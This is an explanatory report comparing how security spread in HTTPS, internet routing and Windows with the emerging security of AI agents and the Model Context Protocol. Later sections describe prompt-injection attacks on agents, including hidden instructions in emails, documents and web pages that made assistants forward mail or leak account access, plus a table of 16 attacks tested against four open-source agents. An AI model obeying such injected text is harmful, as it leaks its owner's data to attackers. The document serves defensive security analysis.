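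### How browser makers discipline certificate authorities

Browser makers also decide which certificate authorities can stay in business. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 certificates for domains that included Google's. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the Gmail traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but kept it quiet. The interception came to light in late August, when Chrome checked the certificate against a built-in list of genuine keys for Google's sites and warned an Iranian user. Within days the main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, although the Dutch government relied on it for its own websites, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

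Symantec was too large to remove overnight, as DigiNotar had been. In data from Mirian and colleagues, Symantec and its brands GeoTrust and Thawte had supplied a fifth of the certificates on the most popular sites. After repeated cases in which Symantec or its partners had issued certificates without proper checks, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, which gave websites time to obtain replacements. Other browser makers followed. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, and Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

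Such removals require evidence, which Certificate Transparency can provide. *Mission Accomplished?* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) lists it among the defences that engineers added after attackers compromised authorities. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so domain owners can find any they didn't request. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Chrome now rejects new certificates that are missing from the logs, so authorities have little choice but to take part.

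### A valid certificate on a fraudulent site

A certificate shows that a server belongs to whoever controls a domain name, but not that this person is honest. A fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a certificate for it like anyone else, and HTTPS then protects victims' connections to the fraudulent site from eavesdropping and tampering. Aas and colleagues report that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, many of them with certificates from Let's Encrypt.

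Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority sees too little of a site's content, which can change much faster than its certificate. They add that an authority can only respond by revoking the certificate, which would disable a whole news site over one malicious advertisement. They would rather leave the checks to browsers, which can block a single page.

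Certificate authorities had long sold a more expensive kind of certificate, which they issued after checking the applicant's business documents. Researchers found that users did not notice or understand the difference, and browsers have dropped the special symbols for these certificates. Browsers also moved from marking HTTPS sites as secure, which people could mistake for approval of the site, towards warning about HTTP.

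### Weighing the causes

The redesign was essential because it gave sites a protocol to adopt, TLS. Researchers kept finding flaws and engineers kept fixing them, so TLS has held up against attackers who adapt. But for fifteen years, most sites didn't use it, even though a working version was available.

Let's Encrypt removed the cost and labour of getting a certificate. Its effect is easy to overstate if one looks only at the rising share of page loads that were encrypted, as ISRG does. In September 2019, its certificates secured 3.7% of new encrypted connections in Firefox's test version. Most connections went to large sites that used other authorities and could afford a few hundred dollars for a certificate. Let's Encrypt mattered most for the millions of small sites that account for little traffic, because they had to be able to adopt HTTPS before it could become a rule for everyone.

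Only the browser makers could make encryption a rule, and they needed cheap certificates to be available first. A browser that had warned about most pages in 2014 would have trained people to ignore the warnings. Google planned its strictest default only after about 98% of Windows page loads from public sites were encrypted. One browser maker, Mozilla, had also helped found the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt. Concentration among hosting companies helped encryption spread, since half of the domain names on Let's Encrypt's certificates pointed to ten networks.

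Legal liability did little to improve web security outside payments. The certificate authority DigiNotar failed because browsers stopped accepting its certificates, and no court had to award damages to its victims.

The slow spread of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that translates domain names into addresses, supports the view that browsers were important to the adoption of web encryption. Engineers published the current version of DNSSEC in 2005, and Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption is still in single digits. Like web encryption, DNSSEC works but benefits early adopters little. However, no major browser warns people about domains that lack it. Secure routing, which also has no one enforcing its use, has spread slowly too.

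HTTPS met all three conditions. TLS worked, a few browser makers could impose it, and they had reasons to do so. Google in particular earns money when people trust the web enough to search and shop there, and its own sites already used HTTPS.

### Security added late to the Model Context Protocol

Bucknall and colleagues fear that MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, will repeat the slow part of this history. MCP already has more than 70,000 potential tool servers, so a change that breaks old software would affect many independent developers. Much of the protection in the specification depends on users, who are supposed to understand and approve every access to their data. Scanning servers' code has been deferred to a later version of MCP's official registry.

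In March 2025, MCP added optional authorisation, which checks what an agent may do with a server. It uses OAuth, an existing standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The person approves the request on the account provider's page, and the provider sends the program a code to exchange for access. The provider must know where to send that code. In MCP's first method, Dynamic Client Registration, an unfamiliar program registers itself on the spot and supplies the address. If the server doesn't check the registration carefully, the code may go to an attacker.

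Many developers of tool servers lacked the expertise to do this safely. Zhou and colleagues tested remote servers that had implemented authorisation and found a flaw connected with this kind of registration in 96.6% of them, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept the codes. The test did not cover servers with no authorisation.

In November 2025 MCP's maintainers switched to a method in which a program identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details. They kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would continue to work. Browsers had the same problem on a larger scale, since they had to keep accepting unencrypted HTTP pages long after HTTPS was available.

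A dispute in April 2026 concerned tool servers that run on the user's computer. The agent's software starts such a server by passing a command from a configuration file to the operating system. OX Security pointed out that MCP's official development kits do not check the command, so an attacker who can influence the file can run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, each with a published description of what it runs.

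Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the design assumes a trustworthy configuration file, and that developers of the surrounding application should protect that file. This is defensible for ordinary software, where someone who can edit such files can often do worse already. It is less convincing if the agent itself can edit the file, since a prompt injection might then supply the command. Either way, the fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a description, so making the change becomes more disruptive with every new server.

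### Who could play the browsers' part

Two lead maintainers, who hold their positions for life, have the final say over MCP, and six core maintainers make technical decisions under them. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these arrangements. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, reserves its highest membership tier for eight companies: Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, and the members of the next tier share one seat. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can veto changes to the charter for the first three years.

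The IETF fills many of its senior posts through a committee of ten randomly chosen participants, and a similar committee can remove leaders. Bucknall and colleagues consider this arrangement more accountable, though they acknowledge complaints that companies dominate the IETF in practice. They warn that MCP's leaders could block a security measure that hurts their employers, though they don't accuse the leaders of abusing their position. They also concede that concentrated control might help security, or even be necessary for it, because a few people could impose a secure design.

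The history of HTTPS supports that concession. The IETF published the standard but could not make anyone use it, whereas browser makers could refuse a connection. For agents, the companies whose products connect to tool servers have the equivalent power. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make such products and have seats on the board. They could agree to reject servers that fail a common check.

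Agent makers have less incentive to reject unverified servers than browser makers had to warn about unencrypted pages. By the time Chrome warned about every unencrypted page, site owners could add encryption for free. An agent maker that rejects unverified servers today gives its customers fewer tools than a rival that accepts them. If the large companies adopted a joint rule, they would remove that disadvantage among themselves, but developers can also build agents that ignore the rule.

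Bucknall and colleagues propose a counterpart to each of the three measures that spread HTTPS. Free, automated scanning and certification of tool servers would correspond to Let's Encrypt. Like browsers, MCP's development kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. Large companies or government agencies could require verification for critical servers, as the White House required HTTPS. Certification would be harder to automate than it was for websites, because Let's Encrypt only has to confirm who controls a domain, while a scanner would have to judge what a program does. A malicious tool server can also behave well until it passes the scan.

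They have doubts about the comparison. Besides the differences in funding and pace, they note that companies may treat agent protocols as commercial assets. They have not measured whether MCP already has a security deficit and argue only that the conditions for one exist. Above all, they point out that such measures can spread a secure protocol only after somebody has designed it, and that for many of the problems with agents nobody has. People's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, but developers replace the models inside agents every few months. A new model may resist old attacks and be open to new ones, so protocol-level protection has less predictable results than it did on the web.

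Verification would help against impostors and careless operators. It would not have stopped the fake invoice reminder described earlier, which contained a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward its owner's mail. The mail server in that example was genuine, so it would have passed any identity check, and the dangerous text was in a message it was supposed to deliver.

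## Why internet routing is still only partly secured

Browser makers could penalise websites that stayed unencrypted, but nobody has comparable power over the routing of data between networks, which is still only partly secured.

### How a false announcement spreads

The internet consists of about 79,000 networks, which exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces the blocks of addresses it holds to its neighbours. A neighbour adds its own identifying number and passes the announcement on, so a distant network receives it with a list of the networks that lead to the block. If several announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smallest block. If the blocks are the same size, commercial agreements come first, and then routers tend to prefer the shortest list.

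BGP itself does not check whether a network holds the addresses it announces. Bellovin described much the same weakness in the routing protocols of 1989. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) recounts how, in February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a small range of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world.

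Thieves used the same method against Amazon on 24 April 2018. Amazon runs a large part of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and announced its DNS servers' addresses in blocks of 512. According to the Internet Society (2018), false announcements for blocks of 256 began at 11:05 UTC from eNet, a provider in Columbus, Ohio. Routers that received them used the smaller blocks and sent queries meant for Amazon's DNS servers to the attackers. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018) explains that the attackers' servers answered only queries for myetherwallet.com, a site where people kept cryptocurrency. Cloudflare's own DNS service accepted the false answers in Chicago, Sydney and several other cities.

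The answers sent users to a fake wallet site on a server in Russia. The diversion lasted two hours and cost users about $150,000, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018). The loss could have been larger, because the attackers controlled part of Amazon's directory and could have impersonated many other sites. The wallet's users had no say in which announcements distant networks accepted, yet they bore the loss, while the networks that passed the false routes along lost nothing comparable.

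### Signing and filtering

The remedy has two steps. First, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record, called a Route Origin Authorization, of which network may announce the block and how small the announced pieces may be. Second, other networks have to compare incoming announcements with these records and reject those that contradict them. The five regional registries that allocate addresses oversee the system of keys behind the records, called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI).

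Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* describes how a router compares a route with the signed records. The router checks the size of the block and the last network in the list, which is the supposed origin. If both match a record, the route is valid. If a record covers the block but lists another origin or doesn't allow blocks that small, the route is invalid, and a network that filters drops it. If no record exists, the router accepts the route as before. If Amazon's blocks had had a signed record and every network had filtered, the 2018 announcements would have failed because eNet was the wrong origin.

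Signed records now cover most routes for IPv4, the older and still dominant form of internet address. Coverage first passed half in May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024), which used data from a monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency. By then, 70% of traffic already went to valid routes, because big content companies and consumer internet providers had signed early. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, found 59% of IPv4 routes valid in mid-February 2026, and APNIC found 67% on 20 June. By October, IPinfo put coverage at 70% of routes, up from 54% a year earlier.

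Filtering is far behind. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that only 26.6% of its measurement points were behind networks that filter in February 2026. The share was 61.3% in North America's registry region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. But *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network-monitoring company Kentik, says invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, which suggests much wider protection. The two figures come from different samples and methods. Chung (2026) told network operators that it is harder to find out who filters than to count signed records.

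An attack on the telecom company Orange España in January 2024 confirmed that many networks filter out invalid routes. Madory recounts that an intruder got into the company's registry account with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its signed records, which made many of its genuine routes invalid. Networks elsewhere then rejected those routes through the same filtering that stops hijackers, and one route fell to less than 20% of its normal reach.

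### A true origin on a false path

An attacker can get past these checks by announcing a false path that still ends at the real origin. Suppose a bank's network has the number 100 and buys its connection from network 200. A distant network normally receives the path 400, 300, 200, 100. An attacker at network 666 announces the bank's address block with the path 666, 100, as if the bank were his customer. The last number is still 100 and the block is the right size, so the route counts as valid. Its path is also shorter than the real one, so networks near the attacker may well choose it and send him traffic meant for the bank.

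The attacker will probably capture traffic from only part of the internet, because networks close to the bank still have a shorter, genuine path to it. But if the bank's record permits smaller address blocks than the bank announces, he can announce one of those blocks with the same forged path and capture its traffic almost everywhere. APNIC therefore advises address holders to keep the range of permitted block sizes as narrow as possible.

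This happened on a large scale in 2026. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs a campaign that began in June, when attackers announced false origins for 13 small address blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. From 19 July they named the carriers' real networks as origins and falsified the path instead. One snapshot contained 1,294 of these false routes for China Mobile, and the last disappeared after 14 October. Chinese carriers had signed most of their routes in the months before the switch, so the attackers may have changed their method in response, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

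Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a newer kind of record, addresses some of these forgeries. A network signs a list of the providers from which it buys its connection. If the bank lists only 200, a network that checks ASPA records can reject the path 666, 100. The attacker could still try 666, 200, 100, but the longer path attracts less traffic, and whether it works depends partly on whether 200 has signed a list too. ASPA tests whether the claimed connections are plausible, which doesn't prove that an announcement travelled along them.

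Few networks have ASPA records, but the number is growing. It rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC (2026), which expected the standard to be finished in late 2026 at the earliest. In *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, Zhang (2026) counted 4,136 networks with records on 16 November 2026, about 5% of all networks and about 90 more than a week earlier. At that rate, the remaining networks would take about sixteen years to add records. The records also protect nobody until other networks check them.

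### Why networks sign before they filter

A network that signs its addresses protects itself, at little risk, wherever other networks filter. Networks have less incentive to filter. Filtering keeps a network's own customers from being sent to a false destination, which Madory counts as an immediate benefit. But hijacks rarely affect any one customer, and much of the gain goes to address holders elsewhere who pay the network nothing. Economists call this a collective-action problem because everyone would be better off if all networks filtered, but each has too little reason to go first.

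The difficulties of filtering fall on the network that does it. APNIC lists old internal systems, incomplete records among customers and the fear of dropping legitimate traffic. That fear is reasonable, because a network that starts filtering will mostly reject other people's mistakes. *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* reports that more than 7,000 invalid blocks appear in the global routing tables every day, and that misconfigurations can explain 97% of them. The network's customers may lose access to a harmless website that a competitor's customers can still reach. This problem shrinks as more networks filter, because the owner of an incorrect record then notices the error and has a reason to correct it.

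Large carriers did much to overcome this obstacle. Smaller networks depend on them for long-distance connections, so a route that the carriers reject is less likely to spread widely. By April 2024, all but one of the largest carriers (those that buy transit from no other network) rejected invalid routes. Zayo, a US carrier, began rejecting invalid routes from other big networks in 2022, but this had little effect because most of those networks already filtered them out. In April 2024 it began rejecting invalid routes from its own customers too, whose business it could lose by doing so. Madory found that the average invalid route was visible from 24% fewer monitoring points in April 2024 than at the start of 2022.

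China's recent progress also came from a few large organisations. Between April and July 2026, its national registry published records for the major carriers, and the signed share of the country's routes rose from 4% to 81%. A single record for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to almost 20,000. Kentik reports that this alone raised coverage in APNIC's region from 55% to 77%. The new records made it easier for networks abroad to reject false claims to Chinese addresses, but they do not oblige Chinese carriers to filter the routes they receive. South Korea has very advanced networks but has signed almost none of its routes.

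The threat of liability has worked slightly against security. The North American registry, ARIN, fears lawsuits over errors in its records, so it requires networks to accept a long agreement protecting it before they use its verification key. Some networks refuse, so their filters ignore records published through ARIN. Madory's measurements suggest the effect is small, since a test route signed through ARIN spread only slightly further than a similar one signed through the European registry.

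Market concentration thus did more than any rule to secure routing. But while a large carrier can refuse to carry an invalid route, it cannot make 79,000 networks filter routes or stop two of them from exchanging false routes directly. Origin checks, the finished part of the remedy, catch accidents and crude hijacks, but an attacker can adapt and get past them by forging the path.

### What a verified agent can pass on

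Agents of different organisations also pass messages along chains, and much current work on securing them concerns identity. Suppose a company's assistant asks a travel agency's agent to find a hotel. One of the hotel websites the agent reads contains a prompt injection asking for the traveller's passport scan. If the injection works, the agent asks the company's assistant for the scan in a message with a genuine signature. The assistant checks the signature and correctly finds that the message came from the travel agency.

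The hotel example only partly resembles the forged path, and the difference makes the agent problem harder. The path 666, 100 contains a false statement, which a signed list of providers can expose. In the hotel example, a complete record of the chain would be true at every step. The company needs to know whose text shaped the request, and it cannot learn that from a signature.

A log of everything the agent had read would help somewhat, because the company could treat each request as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text in the log. But an agent that searches the web has nearly always read something by a stranger, so a company that applied this rule strictly would reject most useful requests.

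Limits on delegated authority are more promising. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says people commonly give agents their own passwords or long-lived access keys, which anyone who obtains them can use. It recommends giving agents separate identities, tied to the people or systems that operate them, and narrow, short-lived permissions. It also describes proposed "transaction tokens", which carry the terms of a permission along a chain of delegation and help ensure that it narrows with each handover. A traveller might authorise one hotel booking under £200, and the agency could pass on no more than that. A hidden instruction could still steer the agent to a bad hotel, but it could not make the agent spend £2,000 if the payment system enforces the limit. Long chains remain difficult, and WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that NIST treats delegation from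 one agent to a second and then a third as an open question.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, by Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), takes a different lesson from networking. Ordinary access control establishes who is acting and what they may use, but reveals little about why they are acting or where the information will go. An agent may be allowed to read medical details for a health application and still do harm by sending them to a restaurant-booking service. The paper proposes running a separate program beside each agent that inspects every message and outside request, and allows, edits or blocks it under rules the agent cannot change. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. The design therefore adds checks of context, some of which rely on language models that attackers might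 also mislead.

### Who could enforce agent identity

A company can impose such controls on its own agents. In the design by Tran and colleagues, the rules come from a central system inside one enterprise, and that system has no authority over a supplier's or customer's agents.

NIST's project is similarly limited: it covers agents within enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed demonstrating how existing standards could identify agents, link them to users, limit their authority and track the sources of their data. The project is meant to produce a voluntary practice guide. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 responses. In November, the demonstration was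 still being planned. In August, an intelligence official told PYMNTS that the US government's own agencies had no unified system for identifying agents.

Private platforms might move faster. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chips run many AI models, has released a platform that combines software controls on agents' identity and authority with optional hardware monitoring. If the few companies that host most business agents required signed identities and narrow permissions, they could have an influence like that of the large carriers. Such requirements would be harder to impose on consumers' agents. NIST points out that a business has little or no control over these agents and may be unable to tell an agent from its owner if the owner has shared a password with it.

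Companies have a stronger incentive to check the identity of agents than networks have to secure routing. A shop or bank that checks who sent a request, and on whose authority, protects itself against fraud even if its competitors don't check. Records of what influenced an agent would mostly benefit the recipient, but the sender would have to collect them and perhaps reveal confidential documents its agent had read. Companies are therefore likely to adopt agent identities well before they exchange such records, much as networks signed their addresses years before many of them began to filter routes.

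## How Microsoft made Windows harder to attack

Microsoft had far more control over personal computers than any carrier has over routing. It wrote the software on most of them and could change it with an update. Even so, Microsoft took nine years after releasing Windows 95 to ship an update that turned on a firewall by default.

### Why any program could change any file

An operating system such as Windows runs a computer's other programs and controls their access to its files. A secure one checks each attempt to use a file, so that a game cannot rewrite the user's letters or the system's own settings. Windows 95 let any program do almost anything to any data. Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, explains why in *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, published in his newsletter Second Thoughts. Windows 95 had to run software written for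 MS-DOS, Microsoft's system from the early 1980s, which had no such checks. Developers relied on the lack of checks, so adding them would have broken thousands of programs.

Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. Early viruses added their code to the end of a program, so antivirus software looked for programs that had grown longer. The Chernobyl virus got around this by putting its code into unused gaps in the middle of the file. Newman cites an estimate that it infected sixty million computers.

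Microsoft already had a sounder design in Windows NT, which it released for businesses in 1993. NT isolated programs from each other and could restrict who opened each file. But a lot of older software ran badly on NT or not at all, and Microsoft did not move home users to the NT line until Windows XP in October 2001.

### The worms of 1999 to 2004

Many worms of these years, including Melissa, ILOVEYOU, SoBig and MyDoom, arrived as email attachments and spread when people opened them. Code Red, SQL Slammer, Blaster and Sasser spread without any action by users. Like the Morris worm, they connected to other computers over the network and exploited programming errors.

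Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, was the fastest of these worms. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take about ten hours at Code Red's rate and a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial rate. In practice Slammer slowed itself down by clogging the networks it depended on, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

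Slammer could spread faster than Code Red, which had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network link allowed. The worm contained no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many network operators blocked it within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited six months earlier.

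Healey, who helped an investment bank recover from Slammer, puts the losses from the worms of 1999 to 2004 at over $250 billion in 2025 dollars. His figure comes from Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), which collects published estimates for 24 large incidents. The total is unreliable because many of the estimates come from popular articles that give no method, and the figures for the costliest worms come largely from mi2g, a consultancy that other experts accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer acknowledges these problems and invites other researchers to improve on his numbers.

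If his estimates are even roughly right, they also suggest that email worms did most of the damage and that the most famous network worms were not the most expensive. Two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, cost about $73 billion each and together account for half of his $293 billion total for 1998 to 2004. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser, which attacked machines directly over the network, together cost less than $11 billion. Blaster is missing from the data.

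### From customer complaints to Service Pack 2

Customers had complained about Microsoft's security for years. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst who said that Microsoft had kept patching individual programs without reconsidering the architecture that let attackers in. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), security engineer Michael Howard recalls that some customers reconsidered using Microsoft's web server after the Code Red and Nimda worms in 2001. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to the company's chairman, Bill Gates, and gave him a book on secure programming that Howard had co-written.

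On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register printed in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. His reasons were partly commercial, because he expected people to avoid Microsoft's new .NET software if they did not trust it. As an example of progress, he cited changes to Outlook that stopped email viruses, but The Register wrote that this simple change had taken "years of grinding public humiliation".

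Microsoft then halted work on new Windows features. Healey quotes an account in which 8,500 employees stopped for two months while security engineers retrained them. A slide published by USENIX, an association of computing researchers, lists 7,000 programmers and one month, but those figures come from a January 2002 newspaper report and probably describe Microsoft's plan.

Retraining programmers did not fix the software that customers had already installed. The Slammer worm struck a year after the memo. Blaster followed in August 2003, exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched only in mid-July, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

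Windows XP already had a firewall, a filter that discards incoming traffic the computer has not asked for, but it was off by default, according to Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004). eWeek's *Windows XP SP2s Firewall Will Be in Your Face* explains that a firewall breaks some applications, which Microsoft had always tried to avoid. Seltzer (2004) argued in *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall* that if XP had shipped with a better firewall turned on, it would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster, Sasser and Slammer.

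Within days of Blaster's appearance, Microsoft decided to turn on XP's firewall by default. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, did this in almost all configurations. A US government alert, CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), warned that the update might harm some programs and advised users to back up their data first. With this update, Microsoft accepted that some software would break, which it had spent years trying to avoid.

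Service Pack 2 also prompted users to turn on automatic updates. It introduced Data Execution Prevention, which marks parts of memory as data so that the processor won't run their contents as instructions. This makes attacks like the one the Morris worm used on fingerd much harder.

### Which change ended the worms

The move to the NT line did not stop network worms. Blaster attacked Windows XP and Windows 2000, both part of that line. File permissions do little against a flaw in a component that already has full privileges, and most home users ran XP as administrators anyway.

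There is stronger evidence that the default firewall helped. It blocked the route that Blaster and Sasser used, and no network worm on that scale followed until Conficker in late 2008. Infection data also suggest that Service Pack 2 helped. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports results from a free Microsoft tool that removes malicious software. After adjusting for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, Microsoft attributed 3% of removals to computers with Service Pack 2 and 63% to those with earlier versions of XP. But the manager who published the data did not give the service pack all the credit, because its users were also more likely to have automatic updates and perhaps less likely to take risks online.

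Another comparison isolates the effect of updates somewhat better. Microsoft stopped patching Service Pack 2 in 2010 but kept patching Service Pack 3, which had the same firewall. Microsoft found that over the next two years, the infection rate was 66% higher on Service Pack 2. People who ignore a free upgrade may also be careless in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

Neither the firewall nor the patches could stop someone from opening an infected attachment. Virus Bulletin (2008) credits the decline of email worms to warier users and to organisations that blocked attachments containing programs. The decline also came about two years after Service Pack 2. According to Rains, in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, worms' share of the malicious software detected in email fell from 95% in the first half of 2006 to 49% in the second. These are shares, so they do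 not show how far the number of worms fell.

Attackers' motives changed too. *Cybercrime 2.0*, by the Google researchers Provos, Abu Rajab and Mavrommatis, describes the big worms as mostly displays of skill. Later criminals wanted to make money from a hijacked computer for as long as possible, so they avoided attention. They infected computers through the web pages people visited, which firewalls let through. The researchers think stronger defences at the edge of networks helped cause this shift. Home routers, which became common in the same years, also discard unrequested traffic.

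The default firewall and automatic updates probably did most to end network worms on home computers. The evidence for any single cause of the wider decline is weak, because Microsoft, its customers and the criminals all changed their behaviour within a few years. Worms survived where patches were missing. They were still common inside company networks in late 2009, and Johansmeyer puts the losses from two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, at $18 billion.

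Still, Microsoft met all three conditions by 2004. It had fixes that worked against network worms, it could impose them by default, and it risked losing customers if it did not.

### Fewer memory errors in Android

There is much better data on a later redesign, the move to memory-safe languages. Slammer exploited a memory error, as the Morris worm had done against fingerd. Programmers who use C and C++ have to prevent such errors themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically, either by rejecting the faulty program before it runs or by stopping it when it tries to access memory it shouldn't.

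Google began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, according to Google (2024), and below 20% in 2025, according to Google (2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share did not fall merely because other flaws multiplied.

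Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Programmers find and remove flaws in old code over time, so a large share of the remaining flaws are in new or recently changed code. If the new code is safe, the total number of flaws drops even though millions of old lines stay in use. Google found about a thousand times fewer memory errors per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. The Rust code was also easier to work with. Reviewers spent 25% less time on changes, and engineers had to withdraw a quarter as many. The switch made Google's engineers faster, unlike Microsoft's firewall, which had broken other companies' programs. Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as giving the wrong person access.

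### Microsoft's lapse in the cloud

Parts of Microsoft did not keep up the discipline Gates had demanded. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to create proof that a user had logged in. They used the key to forge such proof and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

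The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, but stopped after the procedure contributed to an outage, and it had no automated way to replace them ready. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using detailed logs for which it paid extra. Microsoft never established how the hackers had got the key. The board judged the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. The board also recalled the Gates memo and recommended that Microsoft put off new cloud features until security had improved.

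In 2023 Microsoft still had the power to protect its customers, but it probably had less reason to fear losing them than in 2001. A company in 2001 could replace Microsoft's web server more easily than a government department in 2023 could move all its email and documents to another provider. Market concentration may therefore give a vendor more power to improve security but less motive to do so.

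### Agents and Windows 95

Some writers expect agent security to develop as operating system security did. Project Vail's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* argues that attacks on widely used technologies have repeatedly forced their makers to add security, and that the same should happen with AI. Newman accepts the comparison but is more pessimistic, since agents, like Windows 95, are useful because they can do almost anything, and attackers can exploit that.

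He gives examples from 2025. Researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model. They hid instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and some of the instructions made the assistant steal mail or turn on the heating. Other researchers hid white text in a Reddit comment. When they asked Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to summarise the page, it gave them access to a test user's account.

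Newman argues that the main difference is that the science of building secure operating systems was mature by 1995. Microsoft knew what to build and had to move its customers to it. Nobody knows how to make an AI model secure by design, even in principle. He grants that researchers have proposed safer ways to build agents, but says these either restrict what the agent can do or only make attacks harder.

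Newman knew of almost no real attacks at the time but expected that to change sooner than it had for personal computers, which were on sale for 10 to 15 years before viruses became a serious problem. In February 2026, the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent released three months earlier.

### The model as an untrusted user

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, by Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), uses the same history differently. An operating system does not need trustworthy users, because it limits what each of them can do. The paper treats the language model as an untrusted user and the program around it as the operating system's core, which should enforce the limits even when an attacker controls everything the model produces.

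Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. OpenClaw is the original and has the most features. IronClaw gives up some features for security, Nanobot has a small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can reach only what its operator allows. The researchers tried each of 16 attacks up to three times on every agent. They sent some by chat message and put others into "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. Five attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as passwords, settings and the agent's own code.

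| Agent | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable | Worked, of the five a sandbox should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nanobot, sandbox switched on | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The last column supports the paper's case for borrowing from operating systems, because the three agents with sandboxes blocked most of these attacks. But all four agents revealed one user's secret to another who asked for it, and all four would send messages to strangers. None kept the data of different tasks apart, as an operating system does by giving each program its own memory. They put the output of every tool into one shared text.

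The results also depended on the model. The main tests used an open-weight model from the Qwen family. When the researchers replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked, although they did not adapt the attacks to the new model as a determined attacker would. On IronClaw, 6 of the 7 still worked. The better model therefore helped more on OpenClaw, which offered less protection of its own than IronClaw.

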